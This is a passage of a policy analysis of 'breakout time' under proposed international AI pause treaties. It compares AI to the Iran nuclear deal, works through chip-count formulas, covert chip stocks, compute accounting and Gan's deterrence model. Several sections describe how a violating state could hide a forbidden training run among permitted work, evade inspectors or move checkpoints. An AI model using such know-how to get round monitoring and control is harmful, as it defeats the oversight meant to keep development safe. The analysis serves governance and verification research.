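**More chips for a permitted model.** No quantity of 3.67% uranium will explode without further enrichment. But a permitted AI model running in a million copies, or given far longer to work on each problem, might do research that one copy could not. This would take no new training, so no training run would cross the FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that once a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, an agreement has to control inference as well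 as training. Inspectors would find it much harder to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous work than to check that nobody is creating a new one.

The September proposal limits the danger by capping the chips that anyone may hold, but it measures breakout time only from the "best permitted model". That time also depends on how many chips are available, so the starting point for capability breakout needs to specify both a model and a number of chips.

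**Openly seized chips.** A government expels the inspectors and turns every monitored data centre to forbidden training. This is the AI equivalent of what Obama described in 2015, and training-run breakout measures it best. Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that allowing chips to exist at all may leave too little time to respond. If the chips and their supply chain were taken out of use, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter time to keep the benefits of existing AI, and their draft would gather chips into fewer sites, partly so that others could disable them more easily.

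Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies the same objection to Plan A, which pauses the methods while the number of chips grows. Total computing power would be about a hundred times larger by 2033, and on the AI Futures Project's own estimates an intelligence explosion would then run about 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. Companies would also have published algorithms that the two governments had forbidden anyone to use, which a defector could start using at once. The estimate of more than a decade for a covert project doesn't apply here, because it covers only the hidden 1.5% of chips.

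### Why the end point is harder to specify

These measures suit different decisions. Inspectors who want to know how quickly a monitored site could be misused need the training-run figure. Negotiators deciding which models to allow need capability breakout, and a government deciding whether it can safely stay in a pause with a rival needs catch-up time. The covert-project figure is relevant to how long an agreement should last. A single headline number, like the one-year figure for Iran, would suit at most one of these decisions. A government would be badly misled if it took Plan A's "more than a decade" as the warning it would have of an open breakout.

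All four definitions give a less certain figure than the nuclear one, and the largest reason is that their end points are harder to measure. The nuclear end point, a significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235, is a convention that critics of the Iran deal disputed, but inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. The result does not depend on who owns the material or what they plan to do with it, and it will be the same in twenty years.

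Nobody can do this for a prohibited model. A FLOP total is easy to state, but the capability it produces changes every year. A named capability is closer to what people fear, but it depends on further training, how many copies run and how hard the testers try. A test that finds no dangerous ability may only have been a poor test. The September author's two end points may also come at different times. A model might help with a bioweapon long before it could improve itself, and the breakout time would then depend on which danger the parties had in mind.

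Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore requires the parties to assume that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors would have to prove only that someone had broken a limit. The IAEA's figure serves a similar purpose, since nobody has to show that a particular 25 kg would have made a bomb. However, the AI limits would need revising as methods improved, and the parties could disagree each time about where the danger begins.

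## Calculating the time from a stock of chips to a prohibited model

Of the four AI measures, training-run breakout is the easiest to calculate, because a FLOP limit is a fixed number and chips have a rated speed. The full formula adds two things to a simple division of the limit by the chips' speed, namely the share of that speed they reach in practice and the time needed to prepare:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed) + preparation time

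If the prohibited item is a training run above a legal limit, the FLOP needed equals the limit. If it is a dangerous capability, an analyst must estimate the compute it takes with known methods, then divide by any efficiency gain since. A method that needs a third as much compute cuts the run to a third of the time, but the legal limit stays the same unless someone amends it.

The calculation counts only the chips that can work together on one run, which may be far fewer than a country owns. Chips never reach their rated speed for long, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Scher and colleagues assume half of peak speed, which they call "realistic but optimistic".

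Preparation time runs from the decision to the first useful operation. The violator has to stop whatever the chips were doing, load the training data and test the code. If the chips are still in boxes, it also has to build a data centre, which took about four months in the fastest case that Finke cites.

### The draft treaty's limits, worked through

The next table applies the formula to the three limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and to a much larger run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to the 990 trillion they give for an H100 using 16-bit numbers, and runs at half that speed. It leaves out preparation time.

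| Chips | 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | 10²³ FLOP (limit on further training) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban starts) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | under 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | under 6 hours | almost 8 months |
| 500,000 | 40 seconds | 7 minutes | 67 minutes | 46 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, not four. They assume training in 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 work about twice as fast. Switching to 8-bit numbers would let a violator reach the limit sooner, but it would not let a developer do more operations under the limit, because the draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Anyone able to train a whole model in 8-bit numbers could halve every time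 in the table.

The two-year figure helps explain why the treaty leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Their owners could reach the monitored level in a week or two, but a banned training run would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The *Summary* of the treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

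The problem is sites somewhat larger than that. Scher and colleagues think monitors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. By the formula, a banned run takes 23 days on 1,000 chips and almost eight months on 100 chips, which cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. A site that monitors might miss could therefore finish a banned run within a year.

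The draft sets its limit below the training compute of models that already exist, so crossing it would not by itself produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and MIRI says about 30 had passed 10²⁵. Because methods have improved, a new model trained at the limit would be better than an old one trained with the same compute, but it would probably fall well short of the leading models.

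### Chip stocks and training runs in 2026

The 500,000-chip row matters only if someone could plausibly have that many chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and China would have 4.6 million. These figures are counts of chips, not H100-equivalents, and the American chips are faster on average.

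*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Going from 19 million chips to 200 million in three years means slightly more than doubling each year, which would put the stock at roughly 40 million at the end of 2026. Half a million chips would be a little over 1% of that. The 40 million estimate is a rough interpolation between a count in one unit and a forecast in another, and it ignores chips outside the two countries in 2025. The true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

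Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so at that rate the largest runs of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies publish too little for outsiders to be confident how much compute most models used. If the extrapolation is right, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be about twice the size of the largest in 2026.

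A government that openly broke an agreement might also pool the chips of several companies. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a national project could bring forward growth in training compute by two years. At four- to fivefold growth a year, that would allow a training run 16 to 25 times larger than the trend would predict for the same date.

CSIS cautions against reading too much into national totals, because the important number is how many chips a country can concentrate in one laboratory. Applying the formula to all 4.6 million Chinese chips gives about five days for a 10²⁷ run, assuming that every chip is as fast as an H100 and that all of them can work on the same run. Neither assumption is realistic, so the result is only a lower bound on the time.

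### Large monitored clusters

The operator of a 100,000-chip data centre could reach the treaty's threshold for banned training runs in an afternoon, but the draft's deadlines are much longer. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored site from an international airport within twelve hours, which is enough time for the operator to finish the banned run twice. The treaty also gives a government five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. In that time, 500,000 chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations, roughly as many as the largest training runs of 2025. The inquiry alone could therefore last longer than the breakout time, whereas a dispute over access under the Iran deal could use up 7% of that deal's breakout time.

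Any inspectors already at the site could notice the violation at once, but governments would still need time to decide on a response and carry it out. With so many chips, breakout time is almost entirely preparation, and a government could do much of that before breaking any rule, since it can collect data and write code without using the monitored chips.

A higher limit would lengthen the calculated breakout time without making anyone safer. With 100,000 chips, raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP extends it from under six hours to almost eight months. But the higher limit would also let every member lawfully train models with a thousand times more compute. The extra months would come from setting the limit closer to the compute needed for a dangerous model, so a long training-run breakout time can be a bad sign.

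The low limit works better as an early warning. If, for illustration, the danger began at 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator with 500,000 chips would cross the treaty's limit after 67 minutes but need 46 days to reach the dangerous level. Monitors who noticed the crossing would have nearly 46 days left, less than half the 103 days of the Iran deal's slowest procedure. Scher and colleagues set the limit conservatively because nobody knows where the danger begins.

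An operator could also hide a forbidden run among permitted work without expelling inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a check called compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify it, and the operator then shows that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a violation.

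A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 556,000 chip-hours at half speed, while a site with 100,000 chips supplies 72 million chip-hours in a month. A prohibited run of that size would use less than 1% of the month's supply, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's work to rule one out. If the limit were 10²⁷, a violator would need almost eight months of the whole site's capacity, and even a fairly careless audit would catch it. The lower limit therefore gives earlier warning but is much harder to verify.

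Monitors could instead reduce the number of chips that can work together. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between groups of chips is promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another, but the links out of the group carry only enough data to answer text requests, not to train a model. A site could then have 100,000 chips, but its largest efficient training run would use 128 of them, and a run of 10²⁴ operations would take six months instead of six hours.

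That gain would last only as long as the limit on the connections. If a government expelled the inspectors and rewired the site, the breakout time would be the time needed for rewiring plus a few hours. Similarly, if monitors had switched off a data centre, the breakout time would be the time needed to restart it plus a few hours. A low FLOP limit gives almost no protection against the owner of a large cluster, so protection has to come from physical control over who can reach the chips, how they are connected, and whether someone else can disable them.

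### Chips the monitors miss

Those controls don't work on chips that monitors have not found. Plan A estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% untraced, or 3 million H100-equivalents out of the scenario's 200 million. The AI Futures Project also estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, and it puts an 80% probability on that range. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion under *Additional Research for Plan A*, a list of open questions that the group released a day after the scenario.

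The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and one author explained that this did not yet allow for the chance of someone detecting the project. In the branch of the scenario about a covert Chinese project, the project has only about 500,000. The 1.5% figure is thus close to the top of the group's range and six times the size of the project in the scenario.

| Size of the hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Time for a 10²⁷ run |
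|---|---|---|---|
| Project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 46 days |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 15 days |
| Everything untraced | 3 million | 1.5% | 8 days |

Plan A acknowledges substantial uncertainty here and says that members of its team had different intuitions while writing the scenario. Ordinary devices add little to the hidden total. It estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that even the Chinese government could not do that secretly.

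By the formula, the project in the scenario could use its hidden stock to train a model in less than seven weeks with ten times as much compute as the largest runs of 2025. But the same group estimates a breakout time of more than a decade, because it counts the time until the project reaches superintelligence and a decisive advantage, not the time to finish one training run. Getting that far would require a long series of better methods, each found through experiments that also need chips. No one knows how many FLOP that would take, so the group models the pace of research instead.

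### Whether a decade is too long

The AI Futures Project expected superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened, and its scenario delays it to 2040. In the scenario, the two countries pause in early 2030, when an unrestrained race would have reached superintelligence in roughly another year. One reader worked out that the covert project would not succeed until about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for one year's work. The agreement also makes AI research public, so the project could read nearly everything others discovered.

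The authors replied that compute is one of the main drivers of progress and that the covert project would have very little. It would have 500,000 chips, while about half of the world's 200 million were used for AI research before the pause. One of Plan A's authors said in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blog post about the scenario, that the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement.

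According to Forethought, the group assumes that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, thirty times less compute would make the work about eleven times slower, so the last year of work would take about eleven years. The reply's figure of a decade therefore follows from the group's own assumptions. Anyone who thinks it too long has to dispute the size of the compute gap or the rule that links compute to speed.

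Both are open to dispute. If the thirtyfold gap describes the project with 500,000 chips, then under the same rule a project with 1.5 million would need about five years, and one with all 3 million about three. Astral Codex Ten gives "north of a decade" for a rival that has hidden the full 1.5%, but that figure fits the project with 500,000 chips better. The rule is also unreliable at this scale, because it describes adding chips to a large effort, and a small effort may slow down more or less than it predicts.

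The authors' answer about published research is weaker. They say the plan relies on more chips rather than better methods partly so that a covert project would have little to copy. That helps, because a covert project can't copy chips the way it can copy published methods. But the project would gain most from methods that save compute, including any that the two governments had published and then banned. A reader of *Additional Research for Plan A* asked what would stop a secret project from recreating forbidden methods, and the estimate of a decade depends heavily on the answer.

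A single large discovery would be worse than a slow leak. Another reader of the announcement thought that researchers free to publish would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The group replied, among other things, that sudden advances using far less compute than the leaders use have been rare. For example, people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is reasonable evidence about a typical decade, but Plan A also puts millions of highly capable AI systems to work, and their effect on the rate of discovery is hard to judge from past human research.

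The ten-year estimate also assumes that nobody finds the project once it has its chips, but the authors think a project of that size would probably be found. They give it about a 10% chance of reaching AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and they put the chance that the agreement dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50%. Governments that left a failing agreement would have all their declared chips, and the formula gives a breakout time of days or weeks for a stock that large.

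### What the formula leaves out

The omissions in the Iran calculation, such as breakdowns, would have lengthened a breakout, whereas the AI formula has omissions in both directions.

The time that failed runs add depends on the size of the run. With 100,000 chips and a target of 10²⁴ FLOP, ten complete failures would add a little over two days. With 500,000 chips and a target of 10²⁷ FLOP, one failure near the end would add about six weeks. Developers also run many smaller experiments on the same chips before a large run. The violator needs good training data too, and people who know how to use it. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their treaty would restrict.

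Extra chips do not shorten every step. A commenter on Forethought's claim that a hundred times more compute would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster objected that some work has to happen in sequence. If a researcher must wait a week for the result of one attempt before making the next, a larger cluster does not shorten the wait. A formula that divides by the number of chips will therefore underestimate the time for work that takes many rounds of trial and error, and the underestimate grows with the size of the cluster.

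Starting from an existing model would shorten the time. The formula assumes that every training run starts from nothing, but a violator would probably start from the best weights it could get. For uranium, the value function gives the separative work already done on the gas in a cylinder, but no comparable rule gives the value of earlier training. The draft treaty roughly allows for this by setting a lower limit on further training of existing models than on new training runs, and Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

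The formula also assumes that chips at separate sites cannot be combined to train one model. Scher and Thiergart count progress in training across many small sites among the main difficulties for verification.

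## Why AI breakout time shrinks while an agreement holds

Dividing a FLOP limit by a stock of chips gives the breakout time on one day. A year later there will be more chips, better methods will get the same result from less compute, and AI systems will do more of the research. A violator will also have a stronger public model to start from. Breakout time can therefore fall a long way even if every party keeps the agreement.

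Suppose a state would need to train for twelve months on its monitored chips to reach some dangerous capability. If its chips double in number over the next year and methods improve threefold, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, reaching that capability takes two months. After another year at the same rates, it takes about ten days. The time needed to cross a fixed FLOP limit falls more slowly, from twelve months to six and then three, because it depends only on the chips. Inspectors who tracked only the time to the FLOP limit would miss most of the drop in the time to the capability.

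### More chips

Plan A deliberately lets the stock of chips grow, and its figures imply that the stock will slightly more than double each year until 2029. Revenue growth at the leading AI companies suggests that demand will not be what slows this growth. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. This evidence is indirect, because chip factories cannot expand as fast as revenue has.

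More chips matter even if nobody trains a new model. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes it in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), projects that the number of copies of a human-level system would grow tenfold each year, from a thousand to 100 million in five years. The paper would count these copies together as superintelligence even if no single copy had improved. Most of the tenfold growth would have to come from running each copy more efficiently. An agreement that froze capability but didn't limit the number of copies would still allow this growth.

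### Better methods

The best 2026 evidence on methods comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and estimated that those models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The remaining explanations are better methods and data, and more or better research labour.

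METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a description of a method can speed up a rival, then leaking one during a pause can shorten the breakout time of everyone who reads it.

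A halt to large training runs would slow such progress but probably not end it, because researchers can test many ideas on small clusters. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would therefore restrict the research itself.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR measured the speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

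METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI alone multiplied the old pace by about 1.7. A research programme that would once have taken a violator three years would then take about 21 months. Three years is the longest warning time in the September proposal for capability breakout. The same calculation gives 33 months at the low end of METR's range and 14 at the high end. These estimates also assume that a violator could use AI as well as Anthropic does and has enough chips to run it.

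The evidence also comes from one company, and much of it concerns tasks with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to less tidy research. Still, the company's own policy supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have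 crossed an early warning threshold.

Google DeepMind was more cautious. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work and humans remained involved. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) covers an interview published on 29 November, in which the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant that AI was helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true, because a laboratory can automate much of its work before the whole process speeds up, and the interview came later. But the October report is a formal assessment, and an executive explaining recent successes has reasons to overstate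 AI's contribution. The speed-up at the leading laboratories in late 2026 was therefore somewhere between too small to notice and about twofold, with Anthropic's probably nearer the top of that range.

According to Lorica's summary, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The estimate in the September proposal was one to two years.

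An agreement that froze the permitted models would limit this cause more than the others. The models could still do more research if people learned to use them better or ran more copies, but most of the speed-up would already be available when the agreement was signed. Breakout time would therefore be shorter from the start than the drafters might expect. They would also have trouble estimating how much shorter because, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

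### Open-weight models

The September proposal put the best open-weight models six to eight months behind the leaders. If that gap stays constant while the leaders advance, the models that any country can start from improve by about a month of progress every month. If the leaders paused and open-weight developers did not, the gap would close. Every country would eventually have a model close to the paused frontier without stealing or training one, and the countries with the weakest models of their own would gain most.

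Since nobody can recall a published model, the parties could respond only by tightening another limit, such as the cap on chips.

### How long a lead lasts after a halt

Gan's model estimates how quickly a response window closes when a follower restarts in secret during a pause, which separate estimates for chips, methods and public models do not show. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the more advanced country. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

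Call the follower's own research speed a, the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month d, and the gap when the leader stops G. At first the gap shrinks by a + dG a month. Own research keeps contributing a, but the second term falls along with the gap. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / d

Here u = dG / a, the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

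Suppose the follower has stayed six months behind, making one month's progress each month, 0.8 of it from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. More exactly, u is 3.9 and d is 13.3% a month. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4.9, which is 1.59, by 0.133 gives twelve months.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap left, in months of progress | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
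|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for twice as long as its lead suggests.

The catch-up time of about twelve months is an input to Gan's calculation, however. The AI Futures Project proposed that figure and a lead of four to eight months, and Gan calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for both to be true. The required share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the actual share.

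### Why the window closes during a kept pause

The simple formula holds the follower's own research speed constant. In the full model, it grows with compute, which doubles every six months even during a pause. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so research speed doubles once a year.

If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, the gap is the same as on the first day, but the follower's research runs twice as fast. Halving u in the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months, and halving it again for the second year gives 5.1 months. The full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

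Shrinking breakout time undermines any fixed deadline for detecting violations. Suppose the parties agree at the start that detecting a violation within a year is soon enough. If the follower cheats in month twelve and inspectors detect it ten months later, the inspectors have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected the violation.

### The critical window

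Gan then asks how short the window can become before the two governments stop finding the agreement worth keeping. Each outcome has a value to each government, in arbitrary units: 2.5 for a kept pause, 1.0 for an open race, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time, and 0.6 for waiting while the rival gets ahead. These values come from assumed risks and costs. For the race, a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a prize of 3 and development costs of 0.8 give 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

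A government that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p on average. When p is about 32%, this equals the 2.5 from keeping the pause. To deter cheating, monitors therefore need at least about a 32% chance of finding a secret advance within the response window.

In the model, findings arrive at random at a steady average rate, which the parties choose and pay for. To reach a 32% chance of a finding within the window, the average time to a finding can be at most 2.6 times the window, or 31 months for a twelve-month window. As the window shortens, monitors have to work faster, which costs more.

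Each government gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by avoiding the race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At the assumed price, 1.5 buys monitoring that takes 18 months on average to find a violation. Dividing 18 by 2.6 gives a critical window of 6.9 months. The window would be longer if the temptation to cheat were stronger or monitoring were more expensive.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Slowest monitoring that still deters, as average time to a finding | Value of the pause after paying for it |
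|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would leave both governments worse off than racing, which is worth 1.0. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but neither government would choose to pay them. The agreement would end then even though no one had cheated and the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

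Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the threshold, a government that cheated would succeed 68% of the time, so protection in the model depends on the government not trying. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either government would pay for.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Response window at the start | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
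|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 months | never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.0 months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 12.0 months | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | 4.4 months | never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 12.0 months | 25.5 |

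The proposed pause lasts 36 months. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8, after which the scheduled restart would come before a party that cheated could catch up.

Matched safety research makes the pause safer without changing the catch-up time. This raises the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6, which gives both governments less reason to cheat and more reason to spend on monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.4 months.

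Rivals closer in strength have less time because the follower relies more on its own research, which does not fade as the gap closes. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement can start at the baseline cost of monitoring. Halving that cost shortens the critical window to 3.4 months, so an agreement could begin, but by the model's equation it would last only about five months.

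This case is closer to the real one than the main example, in which the follower does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. CSIS estimated that China had about a third as many AI chips as the United States at the end of 2025, though slower ones. With a six-month lag, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model is about 6.7 months if it has a third of the leader's compute and about 7.0 months if it has a quarter. Both figures are so close to the critical window that an agreement would fail to start or end almost at once. Counting chips probably overstates China's position, since a country may be unable to concentrate them on one project or use them as well. Even so, the twelve months in the main example depends on the follower being able to do very little research on its own.

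### How far to trust month 18.9

Gan describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last, and the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence. The dates depend heavily on the assumed risks. In the scenario that supplies the model's technical inputs, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that discovered cheating would prefer to keep waiting and its threat to restart would not be credible. Only after about six months of safety research would a race become survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement could then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing at full speed is much less dangerous, cooperation is worth less, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement ends almost immediately. The time AI takes to advance from automating programming to surpassing human experts hardly matters, since doubling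 it to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1.

The assumption that the stock of chips doubles every six months is the easiest to check against other estimates. It implies fourfold growth a year, which is about how fast the compute used in the largest training runs has grown. The world's stock of chips grows more slowly, and in Plan A it slightly more than doubles each year. If the model is refitted to the same lead and catch-up time with the stock doubling yearly, breakout time is about ten months after one year and a little over eight after two. It would not fall to 6.9 months until about month 35. If the stock did not grow at all, breakout time would stay at twelve months.

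If only chips improve, month 18.9 looks too early. But chips are the only one of the four causes that changes during Gan's pause. If the follower's methods also improved threefold a year while its chips doubled, its effective compute would grow sixfold, faster than the model's fourfold. An agreement that halted training runs but allowed research on methods to continue could therefore reach the critical window before month 18.9, while one that stopped both could last much longer.

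The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. A follower that cheats from the first day, while the leader pauses for all 36 months, overtakes the leader. But it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the capability range first, at month 39.6. If getting there first is what matters, cheating gives the follower no decisive advantage. The window matters only if the follower could use its brief lead, for instance to attack the leader's networks or data centres. That is a reasonable fear about advanced AI, but the model includes no mechanism for it.

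When two countries are at the same level, the window is the time a cheat needs to build a decisive lead. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if building that lead takes a year of full-speed progress at the start, and never begins if six months is enough. The result depends on how much harm a country could do with a lead of a given length, which no one knows.

### Iran's dates

Iran's breakout time under the deal was also going to shrink, but on a timetable the parties had negotiated. The deal was designed to hold it at about a year for ten years. After year ten the cap on operating centrifuges would begin to loosen, while the limits on the enrichment level and the uranium stockpile would run to year fifteen. Critics could object to those dates in 2015, and Ross could advise a future president on what to do when they arrived. The fall to a week came after the United States had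 left the deal and Iran had begun breaking the limits.

If the deal had let Iran double its centrifuges every six months, as compute does in Gan's model, breakout time would have fallen from twelve months to about three after one year and three weeks after two. AI breakout time shrinks more slowly, because research speed grows more slowly than compute and much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The Iran deal avoided the problem by fixing the number of centrifuges.

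Inspectors could also have seen Iran's breakout time falling, because they measured the enriched uranium and centrifuges that analysts used to calculate it. Under a pause in AI development, the obvious thing to watch is the gap between the two countries' best models, but that gap would stay the same at every inspection even as the time to respond shrank. In Gan's example, that time falls by more than half in two years.

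## Whether AI breakout time could be kept long enough

A breakout time can shrink while an agreement holds and still be long enough, provided it starts long and governments need little of it. The case that negotiators could manage this has four premises:

1. AI chips are scarce, and inspectors can count them.
2. Monitors can find nearly all of the chips and see what they are doing.
3. Whatever escapes the monitors, whether chips, methods or model weights, is slow to turn into a dangerous model.
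4. Governments can respond faster than a violator can break out.

The fourth premise, which concerns how quickly governments act, determines how much breakout time the other three must establish. If governments can shut a project down in a week, two months of breakout time is plenty, but even two years is too little if they never act.

### How fast governments could respond

An open seizure is the easiest violation to confirm. If a country expels the inspectors from a data centre, or cuts the connection that reports what its chips are doing, its rival knows the same day. A training run hidden among permitted work takes longer to confirm, because monitors have to establish that the chips are training a new model rather than serving an old one, and the operator can always blame a technical fault.

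In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) points out that monitors who find a forbidden training run only after the violator has finished it and copied the model have "information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants chips that report on training while it is under way and a quick procedure for challenging anything odd.

An AI breakout would be harder to interrupt than a uranium breakout because a partly trained model is a file that can be copied. An air strike in month ten of an Iranian breakout might have buried most of the partly enriched uranium, and Iran would have had to dig it out before continuing. AI developers save copies during a training run so that a crash does not erase all their progress, and a violator could move the latest copy to another site and continue there. Once the model is finished, it cannot be recalled, because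 nobody can be sure of having found every copy. Destroying the chips would still limit how many copies could run, but a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train.

The decision might be quicker than it was for Iran. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China start as the only members of the governing council, and each may gather its own evidence. If one of them is the violator, the other can decide alone, without having to persuade the Security Council. But with no neutral body to judge the evidence, everyone else would suspect it of exaggerating.

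How long it takes to act depends on the response. The first three times below are rough guesses. The figure for sanctions is the one Senator Menendez gave Kerry in 2014.

| Response | Time before it takes effect | What it requires in advance | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off the violator's chips | minutes to days | locks on the chips, with the rival holding a key | hidden chips, copied weights |
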